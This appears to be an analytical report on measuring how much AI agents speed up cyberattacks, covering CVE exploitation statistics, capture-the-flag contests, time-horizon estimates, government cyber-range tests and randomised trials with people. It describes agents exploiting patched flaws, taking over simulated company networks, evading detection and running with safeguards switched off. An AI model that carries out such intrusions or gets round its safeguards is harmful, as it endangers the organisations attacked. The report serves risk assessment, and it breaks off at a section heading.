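The number of CVEs has since more than doubled. VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and its researcher Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching (Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck says the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%. This share is all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, divided by the CVEs published in the same period, so it isn't comparable with the 1% for 2025. The ratio has been falling since it peaked at 2.7% in late 2023.

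Attacks could also rise while the ratio held steady. At 1.4% of 100,222 CVEs, attackers would have started using about 1,400 flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck had recorded 495 by the end of June, so it would have had to add about 900 in four and a half months. The 1.4% is more likely to be repeated from the first half of the year than newly calculated. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's catalogue with several others, shows 674 new listings in the first eight months of the year. That is about 84 a month, compared with 74 a month in VulnCheck's 2025 data.

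Published flaws doubled, while newly exploited ones seem to have risen by about 15%. Zero Day Clock does not divide one number by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number published without creating any new flaws. Counting the flaws attacked soon after publication avoids this problem. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Those earlier figures must also be half-year counts, because the full-year total for 2025 was 336. If agents had made every new flaw easy to exploit, the number attacked within 31 days should have risen along with the number of CVEs.

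### How the mean can fall when nobody gets faster

Mandiant's mean combines attacks that came before a patch with attacks that came after. If *z* is the share of zero-days, *a* their average time-to-exploit and *b* the average for the rest, then

mean = *z* × *a* + (1 − *z*) × *b*

Suppose attackers exploit zero-days an average of 30 days before the patch and other flaws an average of 20 days after it. If zero-days make up 30% of exploited flaws, the mean time-to-exploit is 0.3 × (−30) + 0.7 × 20 = 5 days. If their share rises to 54%, the mean becomes 0.54 × (−30) + 0.46 × 20 = −7 days. The mean falls by 12 days even though attackers are no faster with either kind of flaw.

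The two means are those Mandiant reported for 2023 and 2025, but the shares are invented. Of the 138 flaws Mandiant analysed for 2023, 97 (70%) were zero-days. The gap between zero-days and n-days was wider that year than in earlier ones, so a changing mix probably explains some of the fall in the mean up to 2023.

A rising share of zero-days is a less likely explanation for the fall in the mean since 2023. Google, which owns Mandiant, counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026), and 127 flaws that were disclosed and exploited that year. If the two counts cover the same flaws, zero-days made up 71%, almost the same as in 2023. But with the share at 70%, the mean would also fall by 12 days if the average zero-day attack started 17 days earlier relative to the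 patch. That could happen without anyone turning patches into exploits faster, either because investigators trace attacks further back or because software makers take longer to produce patches.

To measure how fast attackers exploit disclosed flaws, we need to look only at n-days, which are first exploited after a patch is released. Mandiant's analysis of flaws exploited in 2023 found that attackers were most likely to exploit an n-day within a month of the patch, and that they first exploited nearly all the n-days they used within six months.

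### Late detection, missing attacks and better sensors

True times to exploit are shorter than the recorded ones because nobody sees every attack when it happens. First-exploitation dates are also often undisclosed, or companies give only a month or quarter, so CPO Magazine's article *Mandiant* describes Mandiant's figures as conservative. As detection improves, the recorded times get shorter even if attackers get no faster.

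Recent flaws cause a different error, because some have yet to be attacked and the average time-to-exploit comes out too low. If three flaws are disclosed on the same day and first attacked after 10, 100 and 400 days, the mean is 170 days, but a researcher who calculates it on day 200 sees only the first two and gets 55. Grouping flaws by the year of the attack, as VulnCheck does, includes the late ones. But then a surge of new CVEs lowers the median age of exploited flaws, because attackers have more young flaws to choose from. The safest comparison is the share of flaws attacked within a fixed period, such as 31 days from publication.

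More sensors also detect more early attacks. VulnCheck runs decoy servers with real vulnerabilities and began adding their data to its catalogue in October 2025. In November 2026 it deployed decoys running OpenEMR, a medical records program. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of their CVE assignments. The decoys eventually recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which appeared in CISA's catalogue, so a measure based on that catalogue would have missed them all. A measure based on VulnCheck's catalogue would show very fast exploitation that might have gone unnoticed a few years earlier.

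CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses data from real servers instead. Of 332 exploited flaws, attackers had tried to use 36% within a day of publication and 63% within a week. This is much faster than in VulnCheck's data. However, CrowdSec's software recognises only attacks it has a detection rule for, and the company presumably writes rules first for flaws it expects attackers to use.

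Time-to-exploit has another weakness as a measure of uplift, which is that it records only the first attacker. Suppose ten skilled groups each take 30 days on average to attack a new flaw, and a hundred novices each take 3,000 days. If their times are independent and follow an exponential distribution (the same chance of success every day), we can add up the daily rates:

expected time to first attack = 1 / (10/30 + 100/3,000) ≈ 2.7 days

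If agents make the novices ten times as fast, the expected time falls to 1.5 days. If they instead make the skilled groups twice as fast and don't help novices, it falls to 1.4 days. Each change saves about a day, so a tenfold gain for the weakest attackers is almost impossible to distinguish from a modest gain for the strongest. Recording when the fifth or fiftieth attacker arrives would help, because later arrivals include more of the slower groups.

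### Looking for an effect of AI

One approach is to look for a break in the trend when a capable model comes out. Annual averages are too coarse to show one, and Mandiant's average had already been falling for years. Weekly data on n-days would be better, but even that might not show a clear break, because models improve gradually and attackers take time to adopt them. Other events can also coincide with a release. For example, Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws that began in 2024 to companies that started assigning many more CVEs to WordPress plug-ins.

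VulnCheck's table shows one change that coding agents would be expected to cause. Among flaws attacked only after publication, the share attacked in the first month rose from 13% in 2025 to 20% in early 2026. Excluding flaws more than two years old, it rose from 20% to 26%. However, the share attacked on or before publication day also fell. If organisations published some CVEs a few days sooner, some attacks that would have counted as day zero would fall in the first month instead, even if attackers were no faster.

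Google Cloud's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) argues that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, a monthly rate two thirds higher than in 2025. Its analysts attribute the increase to rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days, according to The Record. They call it "possible" that attackers are using AI to compare software versions and study patches. One group attacked a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were attacking it by day seven. An AI agent had found that flaw for a security company, but that doesn't show whether the attackers used AI to exploit it.

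A stronger approach is to compare flaws that agents handle well with flaws they handle badly. If *A* is the median time-to-exploit for the first kind and *B* for the second, before (0) and after (1) a capable model appears, then

estimated effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

Suppose the median time-to-exploit falls from 30 days to 15 for open-source programs, whose patches anyone can read, and from 40 to 36 for devices with closed software. The estimated effect of AI is then −15 − (−4) = −11 days. Better sensors or a general rise in hacking would affect both groups and mostly cancel out. The method fails if attackers shift their attention from one group to the other for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mislead if agents find different kinds of flaws than people do. SecurityWeek reports Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely,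 which makes them attractive to attackers of every kind.

Garrity compared how often attackers exploit flaws found with AI help and flaws overall. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which he considers close to the overall rate of 1.4%. But the overall rate includes attacks on old flaws, and it falls to at most about 1.0% without flaws published more than a year before the attack. With only 14 cases, the rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the data can't show whether attackers prefer them. The data also can't show whether attackers used agents to build the exploits.

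AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says the boom in finding flaws with AI has not led to a matching boom in exploitation. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes one zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Attackers often leave no trace of how they wrote their code, so both figures are minimums.

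### From a patch or a rumour to an exploit

Tests can measure how quickly an agent exploits disclosed flaws, so researchers don't have to wait for real attacks. Skilled people have long compared old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, and an agent could do the same for many more patches at once. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google found an AI framework built to do this. This is good evidence that somebody wants the capability, but it doesn't show how often such a tool succeeds.

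Attackers may not even need a patch to develop an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. The developer could have used it well before the public patch. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, which becomes risky if a leaked hint is enough to find an exploit. But this was one success by an expert, who did not report how often the approach fails or how long it would take without an agent.

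The closest controlled results come from BountyBench and Anthropic's Firefox tests, which gave agents known flaws to exploit. Neither reports the time from patch release to a reliable attack.

A trial to measure how much coding agents speed up exploit writing would have people of different skill levels work from patches issued after the model's training, with and without an agent. The researchers would record how long each person took to produce an exploit that works on an unpatched copy of the software and fails on a patched one. They would also need to count the people who never succeed, because an average over successes alone would understate how long the task takes.

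### How quickly defenders patch

The value of a faster exploit depends on how long victims take to install the patch. The table gives the number of days after the patch's release on which an organisation is exposed to a working exploit.

| Patch installed after | Exploit ready on day 20 | On day 3 | On day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 days | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| 90 days | 70 | 87 | 89 |

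An organisation that patches in two weeks was safe when exploits appeared 20 days after disclosure, but is exposed for 11 days when they appear after three. One that takes three months was already exposed for most of that time, so its exposure grows by only a quarter. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine about findings from Moody's, the credit-rating company. CISA's newest directive recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw meets conditions such as evidence of exploitation or attacks that are easy to automate.

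Speed matters most to attackers who compete for well-run targets, and these attackers are usually more skilled. Criminals who look for neglected servers can wait for someone else to write an exploit. In early 2026, about 30% of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year.

Maintainers have to write a patch before anyone can install it, and AI has given them a large backlog. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Pesoli and colleagues predicted this kind of bottleneck, in which finding flaws becomes cheaper and progress is limited by how fast people can review and release fixes.

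VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports fewer fixes, with only 217 ledger entries marked "fixed", 15 more than in September. The two totals probably differ because VulnCheck counted public ledger entries and Anthropic counted every patch it knew of. Both totals leave out some repairs, because companies with access to Anthropic's models also fix flaws in their own products, and those fixes never enter the ledger, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. However, 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms, so the number of real flaws awaiting a patch is somewhat smaller than the totals imply.

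The backlog helps attackers only if they can find the same flaws. The ledger hides the details until a disclosure deadline passes, by convention 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch. The number of duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise is not evidence that other people are finding the flaws first, though VulnCheck reads it that way. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Most of the unpatched flaws have no CVE yet, so that count would miss attacks on them.

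## Capture-the-flag contests and simulated networks

Hacking contests are easier to study than real attacks because the organisers choose the targets and log every success. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players break into prepared targets to recover hidden strings called flags. Most contests use the Jeopardy format, a board of separate challenges in areas such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). An automatic checker awards points for each correct flag, and the faster team usually wins a tie.

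Large contests also let researchers compare agents with people, since thousands of people may attempt the same challenges. Researchers can compare an agent's rank with theirs, or look at how many people solved each challenge and how long they took. These comparisons depend on who entered. Anthropic's *Cyber competitions* reports that its model Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%, in picoCTF 2025, a contest aimed at high-school students. Nearly 4,000 of those teams solved no challenges.

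### Agents against human teams

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests that the research group Palisade and the training company Hack The Box opened to agents in March 2025. The first contest offered 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges over 48 hours. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, and the best agent finished 20th, in the top 5% of all teams and the top 13% of those that solved any.

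The best agent's developers spent about 500 hours building the software around the model. Another entrant spent 17 hours, and Palisade entered Anthropic's ordinary Claude Code with a prompt for CTFs. Each of the three agents solved 19 challenges. An attacker might need little engineering to get a good result, but the contest was so easy for agents that its results don't measure how much the extra hours helped.

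The second contest, a week later, had 62 challenges, more varied than the first contest's, and 8,129 human teams. The same leading agent solved 20 and placed 859th. Palisade's Claude Code solved only five and placed 2,496th, mainly because Palisade had not set it up to work with the external machines that about two thirds of the challenges required. A low score can reflect the set-up as much as the model. Petrov and Volkov cite an older test, InterCode-CTF, on which GPT-4o's published success rates had reached only 40%. Researchers then spent five weeks improving the agent and raised the rate to 92%.

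Hack The Box ran a larger comparison in November 2025, with 120 AI teams, 958 human teams and 36 challenges. People often supervised the AI teams, so the results reflect people and agents working together. According to Hack The Box, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human teams' rate. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only about 1.7 (apparently 27% against 16%), but the best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams. The only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32.

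This comes closer to measuring uplift than an agent's rank does, but teams chose whether to use AI. If more capable or more motivated teams chose it, they would have had some of the 3.2-fold advantage without it. Hack The Box also sells training for people and agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need both.

By 2026 agents could do well without supervision. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* (claw-stack), an AI team describes running its agents unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026. The agents solved 40 of 44 challenges and placed 20th of 362 teams.

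At Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had a registered agent account. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that these accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags. That figure probably understates what agents did, because a person can submit a flag that an agent found. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, though the challenges also changed. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* notes that the teams most in need of help mostly did not use agents.

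### How agents changed the contests

The clearest break in contest results comes from picoCTF, a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same university, analysed six years of picoCTF data.

| Measure | Earlier contests | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71–92% | 100% |
| Average share of the field that solved a hard challenge | 5–7% | Over 18% |
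| Median time until somebody solved a hard challenge | 40–340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Active first-time participants who solved a hard challenge | 20–26% (2021, 2023, 2024) | Nearly 50% |
| US school teams that solved a hard challenge | About 20% (2025) | 50% |

The top 50 teams all solved everything in 2026, so only speed separated them.

The organisers cannot see which tools participants use, so Kearns and colleagues argue that AI is the cause by ruling out other explanations. They say the challenges were no easier than before. Leaked answers usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came from top teams within minutes of the start. They also argue that a more talented field would have improved at every level, but returning participants became less likely to improve their percentile.

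The first argument relies on the organisers' judgement of difficulty, and the last is weak because a returning participant's percentile falls automatically when newcomers get better. Still, the median time to first solve fell from about 40 minutes to five in one year, just as capable agents became widely available, and AI is by far the most likely explanation.

If so, the school teams offer a rough estimate of uplift for beginners. The share that solved a hard challenge rose by 30 percentage points, or 2.5 times. The data don't show whether students learned from AI or simply handed it the challenge, but that difference need not matter to a criminal who wants access to a server.

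Contest organisers have responded to AI in different ways. Sylvie, in *RITSEC 2026*, describes a rule against letting AI solve challenges autonomously. Another rule required teams to submit flags as soon as they found them, so that no team could explain a burst of submissions by claiming to have saved up flags. According to EPFL, LakeCTF banned AI at its final, which brings 80 people to a Swiss university. The student contest iCTF instead added challenges about agents, which the ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) calls an important milestone.

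Some insiders think the open online format no longer works. Kabir, a former winner of Australia's largest CTF, writes in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that scoreboards no longer cleanly measure human skill. The security company OtterSec explains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that it sponsors fewer Jeopardy contests because their rankings increasingly reflect how much a team spends on tokens. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning team that ran several models in parallel while another model passed discoveries between them. It also notes that agents still couldn't solve most challenges on their own at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON.

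These changes also make contest results less useful for comparing agents with people. An agent that placed 20th in 2025 had beaten mostly unaided people, but one that places 20th in 2026 may have finished behind 19 other agents. Solve times from contests held before agents were common are more useful, but those challenges are old and their solutions are often public.

### Time horizons

Another approach is to measure an agent against the time that people need. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and Lyptus Research has applied it to hacking. Experts first complete a set of tasks, or estimate how long they would take. Researchers then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

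ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *b* is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

Lyptus worked with ten security professionals on a 2026 study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex when each could use two million tokens per task. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* gives the two models' horizons as 3.2 and 3.1 hours.

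A horizon of 3.2 hours means that the model has a 50% chance of success on a task that takes an expert 3.2 hours. If *b* were 0.6, a value invented for illustration, its chance would be 65% on a 1.6-hour task and 23% on a 12.8-hour task, and would reach 80% only on tasks of 39 minutes or less. If *b* were 1.2, the 80% point would be 86 minutes. The model therefore fails about half the time on three-hour tasks, and a much shorter horizon is more relevant to someone who needs an attack to work the first time. Task lengths are measured by how long an expert takes, and the model may finish in minutes.

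If the horizon kept doubling every 5.7 months from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, it would reach about 10.8 hours by December. Changing the test can raise the horizon by a similar amount. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with ten million tokens. That increase equals ten months of progress at the recent rate. Some of it may have come from the second try, since a model with a 50% chance per attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts.

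Horizons also depend on whose time is measured. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used estimates of expert time and gave the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of six minutes. Petrov and Volkov got about an hour for models from a few months earlier, using the median contestant's time between opening a challenge and submitting its flag. Contestants are often slower than experts, and their times presumably include sleep and work on other things. Peters also gave models only one attempt per task, and later listed this as a limitation in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Projecting Lyptus' recent trend back to mid-2025 gives a horizon of about 1.2 hours, compared with Peters' six minutes. Because the methods differ, horizons from different studies shouldn't be joined into one trend.

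The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter success threshold of 80% and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate the previous November was eight months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours. When a model hardly ever fails, researchers can't tell where its success rate would drop to 80%. AISI says that without the token limit, horizons become impossible to calculate.

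### Attacks on simulated networks

A single challenge tests only one or two stages of an attack. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

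*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With ten million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 completed steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

Raising the budget from ten million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek makes less progress. Even an OC1 attacker, with a budget of up to $1,000, could afford several $85 runs.

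Models soon began to finish the ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | Not completed |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 runs | No result published |

AISI reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. Ten runs are too few to rank models with confidence, since two models with the same underlying success rate could easily succeed in six runs and three runs.

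The result for Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July 2026, may matter most for criminals, because anyone can run an open model privately, without an AI company watching. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK and US government centres, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The study also tested whether models could write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. A model that is poor at developing browser exploits can therefore still occasionally take over a weak company network, which supports measuring the two skills separately.

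AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a customer using the public versions might not get the same result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

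### What a high score means

Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level CTF tasks, became a standard test of hacking ability, and researchers have since used its scores in risk models. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task. Cybench can't distinguish Mythos Preview from any stronger model, because both would score 100%. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described companies redesigning their tests for this reason.

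Older challenges also have public solutions, which a model may have seen in training or can look up. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of challenges but 6.3% of those in live contests. The live challenges may have been harder. Better evidence that agents benefit from public solutions is that web search raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

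A contest result can still be relevant to attackers if the agent looked up the answer, because somebody attacking an n-day would also search for a published exploit. But the ability to find a contest solution is weak evidence of how an agent would do against a flaw that nobody has written about.

Milner and colleagues investigated how agents obtained their flags. They took 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges and had two language models reconstruct each attempt from its log. An attempt counted as verified only if the log showed the agent exploiting the target before the flag appeared. Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of the flags met this standard. Counting only verified attempts lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed which models ranked highest.

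Cybench had the lowest verified share, 62%. On that benchmark the typical model recovered flags in 36% of its runs, so about 22% of runs showed a real exploit. (Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3 of model use, which may be one reason these rates are so far below Mythos Preview's.)

Few of the unverified flags were memorised. Reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered nine. In other cases, the agent found the flag on the target without demonstrating an attack. Real networks also contain exposed secrets, including passwords in readable files, so an agent that notices them would be somewhat useful to a criminal.

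A low score can be just as misleading. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges, giving partial credit for each stage and removing known solutions from search results. The best model completed 35% of the stages. But the researchers had excluded expensive models to limit costs, so the result is a poor measure of what agents could do.

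A deeper problem is that contestants know every target has a flaw. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt". If an agent can break into 70% of vulnerable machines but only one machine in 20 is vulnerable, it will get into 3.5% of the machines it tries. It may also spend most of its budget on machines that aren't vulnerable.

PACEbench mixes vulnerable machines with fully patched ones and doesn't tell the agent how many are vulnerable. Seventeen of its tasks have a single known flaw each, and human practitioners' success rates on these ranged from 30% to 86%. In other tasks, the agent must use one machine to reach the next. In the last three, an up-to-date filter blocks suspicious requests to a vulnerable website, so the agent must find a new way around it. The seven models tested in 2025 had some success with single flaws and much less on larger networks,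 and none got past a filter.

Those models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, are far behind today's, so their failure doesn't show what agents can do now. Zero Energy also weakens the objection about planted flaws. The objection about defenders still applies to The Last Ones, where nobody responds to an intrusion and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. If a defender had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the attack would go unstopped only 19% of the time (0.95³²), and a 60% completion rate would fall to about 12%.

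Models may also be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. The security company Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, although only Astra solved Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

### From an agent's score to a person's uplift

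These scores don't measure uplift, even if the targets are realistic, because they don't show how well a person does with or without the agent. The invented figures below show how far apart the numbers can be when the agent alone succeeds 40% of the time.

| User | Success alone | Success with the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who cannot steer the agent | 2% | 15% | 13 points |
| Novice whose agent needs no steering | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
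| Expert | 60% | 85% | 25 points |

The first novice's uplift is much smaller than the agent's 40%, because the novice might choose a poor target, stop too early or believe a false report of success. Such mistakes happen in contests. Some picoCTF participants let agents submit made-up flags from websites that claimed to hold the answers, then complained when the organisers disqualified them. In Hack The Box's 2025 comparison, the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than human teams, often because their agents got stuck in loops.

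Novices may need to steer agents less as the agents improve. Sperisen and colleagues needed no security knowledge to steer Claude Code through RAND's challenges, but somebody had already chosen the targets, and a novice criminal would have to choose targets alone.

For the expert in the table, the agent's score is misleading in the other direction, because it understates the agent's usefulness. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time can still help someone who succeeds 60% of the time, since the two may fail at different points and the expert can correct the agent when it goes wrong.

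In the best run of the early tests on The Last Ones, for example, the agent completed 22 of 32 steps and then stopped, so it scored zero completions. Those 22 steps made up about six of the 14 hours that AISI then thought an expert would need. If the handover took no extra time, an expert who took over at that point would have had about eight hours of work left and finished about 1.75 times as fast as an expert working alone. A novice who couldn't do the remaining ten steps would not have completed the attack.

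## Trials with human participants

The most direct way to measure how much an AI model helps people is to give it to some, withhold it from others and compare how far the two groups get. Researchers have run several such trials for hacking. The largest tested chatbots from 2025 and found mostly insignificant gains. In the newest, experienced testers with a coding agent found 2.7 times as many flaws as similar testers without one.

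### Why researchers assign AI at random

In Hack The Box's November 2025 contest, roughly 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. If *Y*₁ is a team's result with AI and *Y*₀ its result without, then

observed gap = average (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) of AI users + (average *Y*₀ of AI users − average *Y*₀ of non-users)

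The term in brackets is the advantage that teams using AI would have had without it. Nobody can observe this advantage, but if 60% of those teams would have solved a challenge unaided, AI added 13 percentage points and the other 14 came from differences between the teams. The advantage could also be negative if struggling teams turned to AI for help, so we can't be sure whether the comparison overstates or understates AI's effect.

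A randomised controlled trial solves this by assigning access to AI at random. The average *Y*₀ of the two groups then differs only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. They cannot do this with exploit prices or incident counts, because those include no comparable group of attackers without AI.

Meta ran an early test in 2024 with 62 employees, half of them experienced in hacking. They attempted one challenge using only the internet, then a different one using the internet and Meta's Llama 3 model. Meta found no significant uplift from the model. Testing each person both ways kept differences between people from skewing the comparison, but everyone used AI second, so Meta couldn't separate the model's effect from the effects of practice and of a different challenge.

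Randomised trials also have limits. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. Real criminals don't volunteer, so researchers have to recruit students or professionals, whose motives differ. A company may also update its model during a study. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity trial, noticed the same model refusing more requests than before. Another said that a complete novice may gain little from AI on first use and much more after six months of practice.

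Participants in the control group can also cheat by secretly using AI. If a share *c* of them do, and they benefit as much as the treatment group, the measured gain is (1 − *c*) times the real one. For example, if one in five cheats, a real gain of 18 points is measured as 14.4. Some researchers monitor participants' screens or hand out restricted laptops. Others offer an "amnesty" after the study, so that participants can admit to cheating without penalty and have their data excluded.

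### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND classed participants as novices or technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. About half had access to AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

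The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Across skill tiers and chains, the gains were generally not statistically significant.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave participants some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than a steady boost at every stage. If so, chatbots of this generation would mainly have led more people to start an attack, many of whom would still have failed later. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

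Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. So about one in five AI users lost noticeable time to safeguards. The trial measured the help available from commercial chatbots with their safeguards on. An attacker with an equally capable model that never refused would probably have gained somewhat more.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was significant, and both comparisons leave out everyone who failed, which loses some of the benefit of randomising. Suppose 12 of 39 unaided novices finish, in five hours on average. With AI, 12 equally skilled novices finish in two hours on average, but seven weaker novices also finish, in five hours each. The average for all 19 is 3.1 hours, so AI appears to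 make novices 1.6 times as fast, although it makes the stronger ones 2.5 times as fast. The bias could instead exaggerate the speedup if AI users who got stuck gave up sooner.

Researchers can avoid the problem by counting everyone who fails as having used the full eight hours. In this example, that makes the averages 7.1 hours without AI and 5.6 with it. The comparison is fair but understates the time saved, because people who failed would have needed more than eight hours.

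### How an 18-point gain can miss significance

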